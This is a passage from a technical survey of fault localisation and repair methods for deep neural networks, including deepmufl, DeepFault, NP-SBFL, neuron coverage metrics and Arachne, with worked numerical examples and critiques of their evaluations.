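| Line 4: `>=` | 2, 4 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Line 4: `<` | none | 3, 5 | 0 | −0.67 |

Every failing test has a mutant that fixes it, and every passing test has a mutant that breaks it, so α is 1. MUSE gives the first mutant a score of 2/2 − 1/3 = 0.67. Metallaxis gives the faulty line 2 and the correct line 4 the same score, 0.82. MUSE ranks line 2 first with an average score of 0.33, ahead of line 4 with 0 and line 3 with −0.33.

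This success depends on which mutants are in the table. Without the `<` mutant, α rises to 1.5 and line 4 scores higher than line 2, 0.5 to 0.25.

### What deepmufl does to a network

*Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks* (Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes deepmufl. It takes a trained network built with the widely used Keras library and a set of inputs with known answers, which serve as the tests.

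Deepmufl has 79 kinds of change. Many alter a neuron's weights or its bias by adding 1, subtracting 1, doubling or halving. Others replace an activation function, or delete or duplicate a layer. For convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights across a picture, the tool can also change the size of the grid or the step by which it moves. None of the changes uses random numbers, so the same network always gets the same ranking. Deepmufl doesn't retrain the mutants. It runs the inputs through each one and compares the outputs with those of the original network.

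A user can choose between two definitions of a difference. Type 1 counts only answers that flip between right and wrong, while type 2 counts any change in the output. If the network predicts a quantity instead of a class, outputs that differ by no more than 0.001 count as equal. MUSE uses only type 1. Metallaxis can use either type, with either SBI or Ochiai, so there are five configurations in all. The tool scores each layer from its mutants as MUSE or Metallaxis scores a line, and lists the layers from most to least suspicious.

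(For MUSE, the paper's definition of α uses only the mutants of the layer being scored. Taken literally, a layer with one mutant that fixes some inputs and breaks others would always score zero, however many it fixed. The code may well do something else.)

Ghanbari and colleagues illustrate deepmufl with a small invented example. A two-layer network predicts from three edge lengths whether a mold will produce a proper triangle, and it gets only two of six test inputs right. Mutants of the first layer change the answers only for those two passing inputs, so the layer's SBI score is 0. Replacing ReLU with softmax in the second layer changes the answers for three failing inputs and no passing ones, so that layer scores 1. The second layer is therefore ranked as the most suspicious, and the mutant also suggests the repair. The programmer still has to change the code and retrain the network, because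 the existing weights came from training with the wrong function.

### How often it finds the layer

The benchmark has 109 faulty Keras programs, nearly all of which the researchers picked from 8,412 StackOverflow posts. They used the fix in the chosen answer as ground truth. When a post included no data, they made synthetic data that reproduced the problem. A fault counts as found if deepmufl ranks one of the faulty layers first. For the rival tools, naming the layer counts, and in most cases so does describing the cause.

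| Method | Wrong activation function (80) | Other faults (29) | All (109) |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepmufl, MUSE | 41 | 12 | 53 |
| deepmufl, Ochiai, type 1 | 36 | 11 | 47 |
| deepmufl, SBI, type 1 | 31 | 11 | 42 |
| deepmufl, Ochiai, type 2 | 29 | 8 | 37 |
| deepmufl, SBI, type 2 | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| DeepLocalize | 21 | 5 | 26 |
| UMLAUT | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| NeuraLint | 15 | 6 | 21 |

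With MUSE, deepmufl found 21 faults that none of the competing tools found. One was the use of ReLU in the last layer of a network that needed to output some negative numbers, which ReLU cannot produce. Training ran smoothly, so DeepLocalize and DeepDiagnosis reported no problem. UMLAUT recommended softmax, and NeuraLint reported a fault in the loss function.

MUSE's first place is surprising because it did poorly on real faults in programs, which a single mutation can rarely undo. But deepmufl can undo a wrong activation function by swapping in the right one, and such faults make up almost three quarters of this benchmark. That can't be the whole explanation, since MUSE also did slightly better than the other configurations on the remaining 29 faults.

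The comparison also favours deepmufl because it always ranks some layer first, whereas a rule-based tool may report nothing. In a network with two layers, a random guess names the right one half the time, and many of these faults may be in the last layer, where a wrong activation function does obvious damage. Ghanbari and colleagues give no score for guessing or for always blaming the last layer, so 53 out of 109 is hard to interpret.

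Testing all the mutants took 1,040 seconds per program on average. Testing a random half of them took 563 seconds, and MUSE still found 49 faults. Testing a quarter took 341 seconds, and MUSE found 42. The network also has to be trained first, so halving the mutants cuts the total time by only 22%, from 2,192 seconds to 1,715. NeuraLint takes three seconds. DeepDiagnosis takes an average of 11 seconds when it finds a fault, but 1,511 seconds over all programs.

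### When a difference is only chance

A deepmufl mutant keeps every weight that the mutation did not touch, so any change in its answers comes from the mutation. A mutant made by changing the training program and training again can also differ by chance, because training starts from random weights and even two runs of an unchanged program give different networks. If the original reaches 97.1% accuracy and the retrained mutant 96.8%, the mutation may not have caused the difference.

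*DeepMutation* (2018) introduced mutants of both kinds and evaluated them on single runs. A 2020 study found such evaluations unreliable, according to *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed and Makedonski, 2026). DeepCrime, the tool that supplied the artificial faults for Humbatova and colleagues' comparison, therefore trains the original and the mutant several times each. It counts the mutant as "killed", meaning detected, only if a statistical test indicates that the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

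A simple version of such a test shows why repetition matters. Suppose that five retrained mutants all score below five retrained originals. If the mutation had no effect, every way of dividing the ten scores into two groups of five would be equally likely. Only two of the 252 ways separate the high scores completely from the low ones, so a split this clean would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. With three runs of each, there are 20 ways, and the probability rises to 10%. With one run of each, the two scores would nearly always differ even if the mutation had no effect.

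For a single input, the repeated runs give a killing probability:

killing probability = pairs in which the original is right and the mutant wrong / all pairs.

If an input exposes the mutant in three of five pairs, its killing probability is 0.6.

A test on accuracy can also miss a real difference. On a very easy task, every network may score 100% regardless of the mutation. The loss sometimes still differs in these cases, but not always.

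### A fault with no layer of its own

deepmufl cannot find a wrong learning rate. It receives only the finished network, without the settings that produced it. But supplying the settings would not solve the problem, because the learning rate multiplies every step of every weight in every layer. If the rate was a hundred times too small, all the weights may still be close to their random starting values, and no change to one layer will correct the rest. deepmufl would rank the layers anyway, with nothing to warn the programmer that the fault is elsewhere.

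A mutation method could rank the settings instead of the layers by changing each setting and retraining the network. Ghanbari and colleagues considered using DeepCrime for this. They expected it to find more faults, but also to be much slower and to give results that vary from run to run. *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) cites a comparison on one small digit classifier, in which mutation analysis took under 49 minutes when it edited the trained network directly and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime.

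### Mutants modelled on real faults

*Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) reports that DeepCrime's mutations come from 793 real faults. Its designers proposed 35 kinds of mutation and implemented 24, which cover the training data, the learning rate, activation functions, the loss function and other settings. For a setting with a range, such as the learning rate, DeepCrime searches for values that damage the network detectably without ruining it. According to *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), a later tool, µPRL, builds its mutations from real faults in code for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

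Whether these mutants behave like real faults is a separate question. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, tested this on 86 reproducible faults. They compared DeepCrime with DeepMutation++, which edits trained networks directly by adding noise to weights, silencing neurons or removing layers. For each input they calculated the killing probability of the mutant and of the real fault, and then

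similarity = sum of the smaller probabilities / sum of the larger ones.

If two inputs expose a mutant with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, and expose the real fault with probabilities 0.8 and 0, the similarity between the mutant and the fault is (0.6 + 0) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6.

DeepCrime's mutants had the higher median similarity for 64 of the 86 faults, with ties counted in its favour. But similarity was typically low for both tools, with medians of about 0.15 to 0.25 for DeepCrime's kinds of mutation and below 0.20 for direct edits. Removing, adding or duplicating a layer scored lowest.

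deepmufl makes some of the same direct edits. Ghanbari and colleagues had argued in advance that this does not matter, because a mutation used for localisation only has to disturb the network in an informative way. That is a fair defence of MUSE, which needs mutants that repair something. It works less well for Metallaxis, which assumes that a fault behaves like other changes to the same part. The similarity study did not check whether mutant and fault were in the same layer, however, so it does not test that assumption directly.

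Two newer proposals try to reduce the computation needed for realistic mutants. Ahmed and Makedonski drop the DeepCrime settings that tend to produce unrealistic or easily detected mutants. This cuts the number of mutants by up to 55.6% while typical quality stays about the same, but every remaining mutant still needs retraining.

TensorMutation avoids retraining by predicting how retraining would change the weights. Its designers trained 71 small classifiers with and without DeepCrime's mutations, using the same random choices within each pair so that only the mutation could cause a difference. They then trained another network to take the original network and the requested mutation and predict the change in every weight. On nine classifiers held back for testing, the predicted changes pointed only roughly in the right direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.23, where 1 means the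 same direction and 0 means no relation. Their overall error was slightly higher than that of predicting no change.

On 12 real faults, TensorMutation's mutants had a median similarity of 0.181, compared with 0.130 for DeepCrime and 0.058 for DeepMutation++. Only the advantage over DeepMutation++ was statistically significant. Random changes of the same size reached 0.117, so much of the resemblance may come from the amount of damage rather than its pattern.

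If a wrong learning rate changes weights throughout a network in a recognisable way, a localisation tool might identify the error from the trained weights, even though no single layer is at fault. The TensorMutation paper suggests this use but does not test it.

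## Ranking neurons by their activity on failing inputs: DeepFault

One can also look for a fault in a trained network without changing the network. Spectrum-based localisation looks for faults in programs by recording which lines run, but every neuron in a network runs on every input. In *DeepFault*, Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019) instead record whether each neuron was active, meaning that its activation exceeded a preset threshold. They present their method, also called DeepFault, as the first to apply fault localisation to neurons.

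### Four counts and three formulas

Let *f* be the number of failing inputs on which a neuron is active, and *p* the number of passing ones. If there are *F* failing and *P* passing inputs in total, the neuron is inactive on *F* − *f* failing and *P* − *p* passing inputs. DeepFault can turn these four counts into a suspiciousness score with any of three formulas from software engineering:

Tarantula score = (*f*/*F*) / (*f*/*F* + *p*/*P*)

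Ochiai score = *f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *p*))

D* score = *f*ˣ / (*p* + *F* − *f*)

Ochiai is the formula that Metallaxis applies to mutants. In D* (pronounced "D-star"), *x* is an exponent that the user chooses.

The formulas can disagree. Suppose that a network gets 100 inputs wrong and 900 right, and that two of its neurons respond as follows:

| Neuron | Active on failing inputs | Active on passing inputs | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* with exponent 2 |
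|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 100 | 300 of 900 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 20 |
| B | 30 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 11.25 |

Neuron A is active in most of the failures and in a third of the successes. Its Tarantula score is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.33) = 0.71, and its D* score is 80² / (300 + 20) = 20. Neuron B is active on only 40 inputs, and the network gets 30 of them wrong, but it is inactive in the other 70 failures. Tarantula and Ochiai rank B first, while D* ranks A first.

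The exponent in D* sets how much weight the number of failures gets. With an exponent of 1, B would rank first, scoring 0.375 to A's 0.25. With an exponent of 3, which Eniser and colleagues use, A ranks first, scoring 1,600 to B's 337.5. No neuron is known to be faulty, so there is no way to tell which ranking is right.

### Exciting the suspicious neurons

DeepFault scores only the neurons in the hidden layers, between the input and the output. Eniser and colleagues treat the input neurons as correct by construction, since they only hold the pixels, and consider the output neurons to have little influence of their own. The analysis runs separately for each class, so it might compare the sevens a network misreads with those it reads correctly. If two neurons have the same score, the one nearer the output ranks higher.

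The second half of the method builds new inputs that excite the top-ranked neurons:

1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly.
2. For each suspicious neuron, compute how fast its activation would rise if each pixel became a little brighter. This is a gradient, as in training, but with one entry per pixel instead of one per weight.
3. Average these gradients over the suspicious neurons and move every pixel in the direction that raises the activations, by at most 10% of the pixel's range.
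4. Give the altered image to the network.

Eniser and colleagues tried this on three classifiers for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and three for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The digit networks were about 95% to 97% accurate and had 150 or 160 hidden neurons. The photograph networks were 70% to 76% accurate and much larger, with up to 1.25 million weights. For comparison, they also excited randomly chosen neurons, distributed across the layers roughly as the suspicious ones were. The network had classified every image correctly before it was altered, so any accuracy below 100% is due to the alteration. The table gives the accuracy after exciting ten neurons.

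| Network | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 hidden layers | 23% | 20% | 23% | 75% |
| Digits, 6 hidden layers | 40% | 23% | 26% | 86% |
| Digits, 8 hidden layers | 13% | 13% | 13% | 87% |
| Photographs, 4 fully connected hidden layers | 20% | 16% | 90% | 79% |
| Photographs, 2 fully connected hidden layers | 47% | 47% | 100% | 84% |
| Photographs, 1 fully connected hidden layer | 62% | 88% | 92% | 91% |

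On the digits, all three formulas find neurons that cause far more errors than random ones do. On the photographs, D* does no better than random selection, which Eniser and colleagues attribute to its tendency to select neurons in the early layers, which have less influence on the final answer. On the last network, with 50 neurons instead of ten, images aimed at the neurons Ochiai selected confused the network less than images aimed at random neurons, with an average loss of 0.04 compared with 0.48.

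### What the altered images prove

The experiment shows that exciting the suspicious neurons is a good way to cause errors, which is useful for generating difficult test images. Eniser and colleagues conclude that the weights of these neurons are insufficiently trained, but the experiment doesn't show that.

Adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes, can fool most image classifiers. A search that follows gradients tends to find them whatever its target. When Eniser and colleagues excited a single randomly chosen neuron in the digit networks, the networks misread between 41% and 61% of the images. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) raises the same concern about a related family of testing methods, arguing that they probably find errors because of the adversarial search itself.

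The suspicious neurons caused more errors than random ones, so the ranking must contain some information, but the neurons it identifies may be healthy. Suppose that DeepFault compares sevens that a network misclassifies as ones with sevens that it classifies correctly. The neurons that are active on the first group and inactive on the second may simply be those that respond to ones. An altered seven that activates them will look like a one to the network. Their weights could still be good, and the network may need them to recognise real ones. No specification defines when a neuron should be active or what a weight should be.

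Repairing the suspicious weights would be a more direct test. Eniser and colleagues left this for future work, but another method, GenMuNN, uses neuron spectra for repair.

### When is a neuron active?

Unlike a line of code, which either runs or does not, a neuron can be active to different degrees, so its Tarantula score depends on the threshold above which it counts as active. If neuron B in the example responds weakly to many ordinary inputs, it might count as active on 60 failing and 500 passing inputs under a lower threshold. Its score would then fall from 0.96 to 0.52, although the network and the inputs are the same.

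This problem had come up in testing research with neuron coverage, which *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced. Neuron coverage is modeled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. It measures the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test. *DeepXplore* proposed it because a few inputs run nearly all the code of a neural network, which makes code coverage a poor measure of how thorough the tests are. Full neuron coverage is harder to reach. All 10,000 MNIST test images together activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit classifiers.

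These percentages depend heavily on the threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, scaled each layer's activations to run from 0 to 1 and measured coverage in eight networks. Average coverage was 86% at a threshold of 0, 23% at 0.2, 5% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.75.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also tested whether higher coverage makes a set of tests better. They took two standard methods for making adversarial examples and added a term that rewards spreading activity more evenly over the neurons. They used these methods to build 2,095 sets of test images with different amounts of coverage, then compared coverage with the share of images that fooled the network. Of 64 correlations, two were strong and positive, while 33 were negative. In one case, they started with 30 images of each digit and raised coverage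 by about 40%, after which 45% of the network's answers were "8". Eights activate more neurons than other digits, so it is easy to raise coverage by making every image look like an eight.

The search for better measures continued after these results. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen variants proposed between 2017 and 2024. The newest test, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), covers transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, including versions of GPT-2 and LLaMA. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise did. Coverage therefore seems to rise when an input is new, whether or not the network gets it wrong. It was better at measuring how varied a set of tests is, behaving as expected in 26 of 33 configurations for one kind of variety and 30 of 33 for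 another.

One of these variants, NLC, drops the threshold and measures how widely the activations vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that adding tests can lower this measure of coverage. Two tests that give a neuron activations of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100, but adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC avoids this by ignoring any test that would lower the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues attribute the problem to networks lacking natural units like a program's lines and branches.

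If neuron coverage fails, DeepFault does not necessarily fail too, because coverage counts how many neurons a set of tests activates, while DeepFault identifies which neurons are active when the network is wrong. Kim and colleagues also object to judging coverage by the number of errors found, because a few very difficult tests may reveal many errors and cover little. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that even for ordinary programs, line coverage is not strongly correlated with test effectiveness. The doubt about the threshold does apply to DeepFault, however.

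### One neuron, several features

*DeepXplore* assumed that each neuron independently extracts one feature of the input. Harel-Canada and colleagues reject this assumption, citing visualisations in which a single neuron responds to cats, foxes and cars. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons and using each neuron for several features. Interpretability researchers call this superposition.

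A small invented case shows what this does to a ranking. Two neurons represent three kinds of image:

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 |
| Fox | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Suppose the network correctly classifies 450 cats and 450 cars but misclassifies 100 foxes. With a threshold of 0.5, each of the two neurons is active on all 100 failing inputs and on half of the passing ones, so both have a Tarantula score of 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. They are active together on every fox and on nothing else, so the pair would get the highest possible score, 1, if it were scored as a unit. Even then, changing either neuron's weights to correct the errors on foxes could make the network misclassify cats or cars.

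### Ranking paths instead of neurons

Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) address part of this problem in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that a fault spreads from layer to layer, so a method should look for faulty paths through the network. Their method, NP-SBFL, first uses layer-wise relevance propagation to find the neurons that mattered for each answer. This technique divides the score of the network's answer among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats the division layer by layer back to the input. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 0.9 and two earlier neurons contributed 2 and 1 to its sum, they receive 0.6 and 0.3.

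In each layer, NP-SBFL keeps the smallest group of neurons whose relevance adds up to more than 70% of the answer's score. It counts how often these neurons are active on failing and passing inputs and scores them with Tarantula, Ochiai or Barinel, which is the same as the SBI formula that Metallaxis can use. The highest-scoring neurons of each layer form the suspicious path. To test the path, the method alters images as DeepFault does, but it activates the neurons one layer at a time while trying to keep those in earlier layers active.

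NP-SBFL still scores each neuron separately. In the fox example, it would give both neurons the same score if both mattered for every answer, and the scores would not reflect that the two are active together only on foxes. The method treats neurons as a path only when it links them and excites them together.

Hashemifar and colleagues tested NP-SBFL on digit and photograph networks with the same layer sizes as DeepFault's. They report a "fault detection rate" of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault. The first figure uses Tarantula and the second uses Ochiai, since each method did best with a different formula. Averaging their results for the six networks, with three numbers of suspicious neurons each, shows how much depends on this choice:

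| Formula | Detection rate, DeepFault | Detection rate, paths | Accuracy on altered images, DeepFault | Accuracy on altered images, paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | 34% | 97% | 62% | 33% |
| Ochiai | 90% | 61% | 72% | 27% |

The path method has a far higher detection rate than DeepFault with Tarantula, but a far lower one with Ochiai. It causes more errors with either formula, so the two measures do not always rank the methods the same way.

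The detection rate measures whether misclassified images activate the suspicious neurons, not how often the network is wrong. With Ochiai on the last photograph network, DeepFault had a detection rate of 100%, yet the network classified more than 99% of the altered images correctly. On the digits, when the path method used Ochiai and one neuron per layer, fewer than 2% of the altered images activated the suspicious path. The networks misclassified 53% to 67% of all the altered images, so activating that path cannot have caused most of the errors.

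The path method may also have produced more errors simply because it changed the images more. With Tarantula, it changed the digit images about twice as much as DeepFault did, measured by the total change over all pixels, and a larger change is more likely to fool a classifier. On four further image collections, including clothes, faces and road signs, accuracy on the altered images fell to between 20% and 43%. Hashemifar and colleagues did not compare their paths with random ones, although DeepFault had been compared with random selection. They also accept that a misclassification need not indicate a bug, because no trained network is guaranteed to be right every time.

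## Searching for better weights: Arachne

DeepFault only ranks neurons, while Arachne, a tool from the same year, ranks individual weights and then changes them to repair the network. Sohn, Kang and Yoo described it in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and modelled it on generate-and-validate tools such as GenProg. They revised it heavily for a 2022 journal article, *Arachne*.

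### GenProg's scheme, with numbers instead of code

Arachne repairs a trained classifier using a repair set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong and inputs that it gets right. These correspond to the failing tests that GenProg tries to fix and the passing tests that it tries to protect. Like GenProg, Arachne narrows the search to a few suspicious parts and then improves a population of candidate patches. Each patch lists new values for about ten weights, instead of GenProg's edits to statements, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

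GenProg's score counts the tests that a variant passes, so an edit that almost fixes a test does not raise the score. Arachne can also use the loss, which falls a little whenever the network's output gets closer to the right answer. But GenProg can reuse code that a programmer wrote elsewhere in the program, and a network has no equivalent source of repairs. Arachne therefore draws its first candidate values at random from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the other weights in the layer.

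### Choosing the weights

Suppose a digit classifier classifies an image of a 7 as a 1, giving "1" a probability of 33% and "7" a probability of 20%. One weight in its last layer, *w* = 0.4, connects a hidden neuron to the score for "7". The neuron's activation on this image is 1.5.

Arachne first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight. In the last layer of a typical classifier, this is the difference between the probability the network gives the class and the probability it should give, multiplied by the activation. For *w* that is (0.2 − 1) × 1.5 = −1.2. The gradient is negative, so raising *w* would lower the loss, but Arachne ignores the sign when choosing weights and uses the size, 1.2.

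The second measure is the weight's forward contribution, the amount it currently adds to the next neuron's sum. For *w*, this is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Sohn and colleagues use both measures because a weight may strongly influence the answer without being responsible for the error.

The first version covers only the last layer. It keeps the 20 weights with the largest gradients for each failing input, then computes their forward contributions. The 2022 version also covers other layers, so it has to account for the layers that follow. It divides each weight's contribution by the sum of all contributions to the same neuron, then multiplies the result by that neuron's effect on the network's output. If the contributions to the score for "7" add up to 3, *w*'s share is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. This neuron is itself an output, so its effect on the output is 1.

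The 2022 version also computes both measures on an equal number of passing inputs and combines the results:

score = value on failing inputs / (1 + value on passing inputs).

If *w* has a gradient of 0.2 and a forward contribution of 0.25 on the passing inputs, its two scores are 1.2 / 1.2 = 1 and 0.2 / 1.25 = 0.16. The 1 added to each denominator prevents division by zero, but it also means that passing inputs hardly affect the score when their gradients are far below 1, as they often are.

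Finally, Arachne keeps every weight that no other weight beats on both scores. This set is the Pareto front.

| Weight | Gradient score | Forward score | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | 1.0 | 0.16 | yes |
| *u* | 1.4 | 0.05 | yes |
| *v* | 0.3 | 0.40 | yes |
| *z* | 0.8 | 0.10 | no, *w* beats it on both |

So the front contains good compromises like *w*, but also weights like *u* and *v* that score high on only one measure.

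### Searching for new values

A candidate patch in this example is a list of three numbers, one each for *w*, *u* and *v*. Arachne starts with 100 such lists.

The first version improves them by particle swarm optimisation, which treats each list as a particle that moves through the space of possible values. In every round,

new velocity = 0.73 × (old velocity + *r*₁ × (own best − position) + *r*₂ × (swarm's best − position)),

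where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are random numbers and the two "bests" are the best positions that the particle and the whole swarm have found so far. Take a particle at rest whose value for *w* is 0.5, which is also its own best. If the swarm's best is 0.9 and *r*₂ is 1, the value moves by 0.73 × 0.4 = 0.29, to 0.79.

The 2022 version uses differential evolution instead. It builds a rival to each list from three other lists:

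rival = first + *F* × (second − third),

with *F* drawn at random between 0.5 and 1. If the three lists have 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5 as their values for *w* and *F* is 0.5, the rival's value is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Each number in the list takes its new value with a probability of about 70% and otherwise stays the same. The rival replaces the old list if its fitness is at least as high. Both searches end after 100 rounds, or earlier if ten rounds bring no improvement.

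Fitness measures how good a candidate patch is. The first version uses

fitness = (fixed + 1) / (loss on failing inputs + 1) + (intact + 1) / (loss on passing inputs + 1),

where "fixed" counts the failing inputs that the patched network gets right and "intact" counts the passing inputs that it still gets right. The balance depends on how many inputs of each kind there are. With one failing input and 200 passing ones, the first term can never exceed 2, while the second can reach 201, so the search is very cautious. If most of the inputs are failing ones, it becomes reckless.

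In the 2022 version each input scores 1 if the patched network gets it right and 1 / (loss + 1) if not, and

fitness = sum of scores on passing inputs + α × sum of scores on failing inputs.

Raising *w* from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 to the network's score for "7" on the misread image. The score for "1" was only about 0.5 higher, so the network now classifies the image as "7". The image's score in the fitness function was 0.38, because its loss was 1.6. That score is now 1, so with α at its default of 10, fitness rises by 10 × 0.62 = 6.2.

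But some images of a 1 also activate this neuron. If "1" was only slightly ahead of "7" on such an image, the network now classifies it as a 7. If the network still gives "1" a probability of 40%, the image's score falls from 1 to 0.52. At the default setting, the search would therefore accept breaking a dozen images of a 1 to repair a single image of a 7.

### Does the choice of weights matter?

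For their first experiments, Sohn and colleagues stopped training three image classifiers early, at 85% to 87% training accuracy. One was for small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST), one for photographs (CIFAR-10), and one for German traffic signs in 43 classes. In each of 30 runs per classifier, Arachne tried to correct the classification of one misclassified training image. A run succeeded if the classifier then got that image right and still got right 200 other images it had classified correctly before.

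Arachne succeeded in 20% of runs on clothes, 63% on traffic signs and 37% on photographs when it used its full method of choosing weights. It succeeded in 27% of runs on traffic signs and 20% on photographs when it chose weights by the gradient alone. It repaired nothing in any run when it chose weights at random from the last layer.

Sohn and colleagues concluded that localisation is necessary, but the comparison was uneven. The gradient-only and random methods chose as many weights as there were failing inputs, which here means one, while the full method could choose several. The random method is a very weak baseline because it chose only one weight out of thousands.

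The 2022 article makes a fairer comparison. The classifiers were fully trained, and the repair set contained a random tenth of their errors on test images. All three methods chose the same number of weights, between 8 and 14 depending on the classifier. The table gives averages over 30 runs.

| Images | Choice of weights | Failing inputs fixed | Passing inputs broken | Net change in correct answers |
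|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | full method | 10.8% | 3.1% | −14.4 |
| Photographs | gradient only | 13.6% | 5.9% | −103.4 |
| Photographs | random | 1.7% | 0.1% | +9.1 |
| Clothes | full method | 8.7% | 0.7% | −17.2 |
| Clothes | gradient only | 9.5% | 0.8% | −20.0 |
| Clothes | random | 5.4% | 0.3% | −6.2 |
| Traffic signs | full method | 13.0% | 0.7% | +7.5 |
| Traffic signs | gradient only | 10.7% | 0.8% | −8.1 |
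| Traffic signs | random | 0.9% | 0.0% | +4.8 |

(The article's text says that the full method broke only 0.3% of the photographs, but the net loss of 14 correct answers fits the 3.1% in its results table.)

Random choice now fixes some failing inputs. On clothes, changing eight random weights fixed more than half as many as changing eight carefully chosen ones, probably because some images lie so close to the border between two classes that almost any change can move them across. The full method still fixes clearly more of the inputs it is given, especially on photographs and traffic signs. Its main advantage over using the gradient alone is that it does less damage. But on two of the three classifiers, changing random weights led to more correct answers overall than the full method did, and the clothes classifier gave even more without any repair. *RepTran* (2026), a repair method for transformers,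 keeps random choice as a baseline, with between 11 weights (Arachne's average) and 944.

### Leverage is not cause

As expected, a search does better with weights that have large gradients. Small changes to these weights have a large effect on the loss, so the search's success with them doesn't show that they caused the failure.

The first experiment illustrates this because the cause of the errors is known. The classifiers performed badly because Sohn and colleagues had stopped training them early, which affects the weights in every layer. Arachne still fixed many of the errors by changing a few weights in the last layer. Similarly, a programmer could repair the Tcas function by changing the comparison on line 4 and leaving the faulty line 2 alone.

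The weights Arachne chooses depend on the type of error. When Sohn and colleagues ran it 30 times on images that the photograph classifier had misclassified in the same way, it chose about five weights per run but only 86 different weights across all the runs. With random mixtures of mistakes, the total was 145. The weights specific to a type of error may only be those that feed the two classes involved.

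In the 2022 article, Sohn and colleagues also tested localisation on a fault whose location they knew. They picked one weight and added random noise to it until at least 0.1% of the answers on the test images changed. They then measured how often Arachne ranked the altered weight above another weight chosen at random. It did so about 99.5% of the time for clothes and photographs and almost always for traffic signs. The gradient alone did so 92.4% of the time for clothes, 98.8% for photographs and almost 100% for traffic signs.

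These figures are less impressive than they look. The clothes classifier has 79,400 weights, so if the ranking covers all of them, more than 400 weights rank ahead of the altered one on average, and a patch changes only about eight. The test also favours the method, because Sohn and colleagues planted faults in weights with an above-average gradient and kept only alterations that changed enough answers. They decline to say whether a trained network that makes ordinary mistakes contains a fault at all.

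### Unseen inputs of the same kind

A patch should also reduce the same mistake on new images, since fixing only the images in the repair set would be of little use. In the 2019 experiments, patches fitted to five images of cats that the network had misclassified as dogs reduced this mistake by 27.5% in the training data and by 21.3% in the test data.

In 2022, Sohn and colleagues split the test images in half and gave Arachne all the examples of one type of mistake from the first half. The next table shows the repair rate, the share of these mistakes that disappeared, for each classifier's most common type of mistake.

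| Mistake | Images in the repair set | Unseen images |
|---|---|---|
| Cats called dogs | 83% | 71% |
| Shirts called T-shirts | 75% | 59% |
| One traffic sign taken for another | 53% | 47% |

Over the ten most frequent types of mistake, the patches kept on average 88% of their repair rate on unseen photographs and 76% on unseen clothes. For traffic signs, this percentage varied too widely to mean much, because many of these mistakes occur only about a dozen times. The averages also leave out mistakes that Arachne could not repair at all. One entry lists −1 repaired traffic signs, so these counts must be the fall in the number of mistakes of that type. An image may therefore count as repaired even if the network now gets it wrong in a different way.

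By this measure the patches generalise much better than one might expect from a change to ten weights, but the damage they do generalises too. On unseen photographs, the patch for the first mistake raised the accuracy on cats by 40 percentage points and lowered the accuracy on dogs by 37. A network that answers "cat" more often would produce this pattern without being any better at telling the two animals apart. In their first paper, Sohn and colleagues similarly describe a patch as a shift in the network's priorities and not as learning. With α at 1 instead of 10, accuracy on the two classes changed by only about 6 and 4 points.

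Such a trade is sometimes worth making. Sohn and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, which is far more dangerous than other mistakes. They also tried Arachne on a classifier that guesses gender from photographs of faces and made many more mistakes on women, who appear in only 22% of the images. The patch lowered the error rate on unseen images of women from 13.2% to 11.5% but raised it on men from 2.7% to 5.6%. This narrowed the gap, mostly because the classifier got worse at recognising men. If the test images have the same proportions as the whole collection, the patch added about six errors on men for every one it removed on women.

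The side effects of patches also accumulate. In the first paper, Arachne fixed 15 of 20 errors in a fully trained photograph classifier, attempting them one after another, and accuracy on unseen images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%.

For repairing one urgent mistake, Arachne compares well with Apricot, an earlier method that alternates weight changes with further training. Across 15 combinations of classifier and mistake, Arachne corrected 61.3% of the unseen examples of the mistake, and Apricot corrected 10.2%. Arachne took between 2 and 23 minutes, while Apricot took hours, even though Sohn and colleagues had shortened Apricot's training. However, Apricot often achieved better overall accuracy.

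### Looking back through training: NeuRecover

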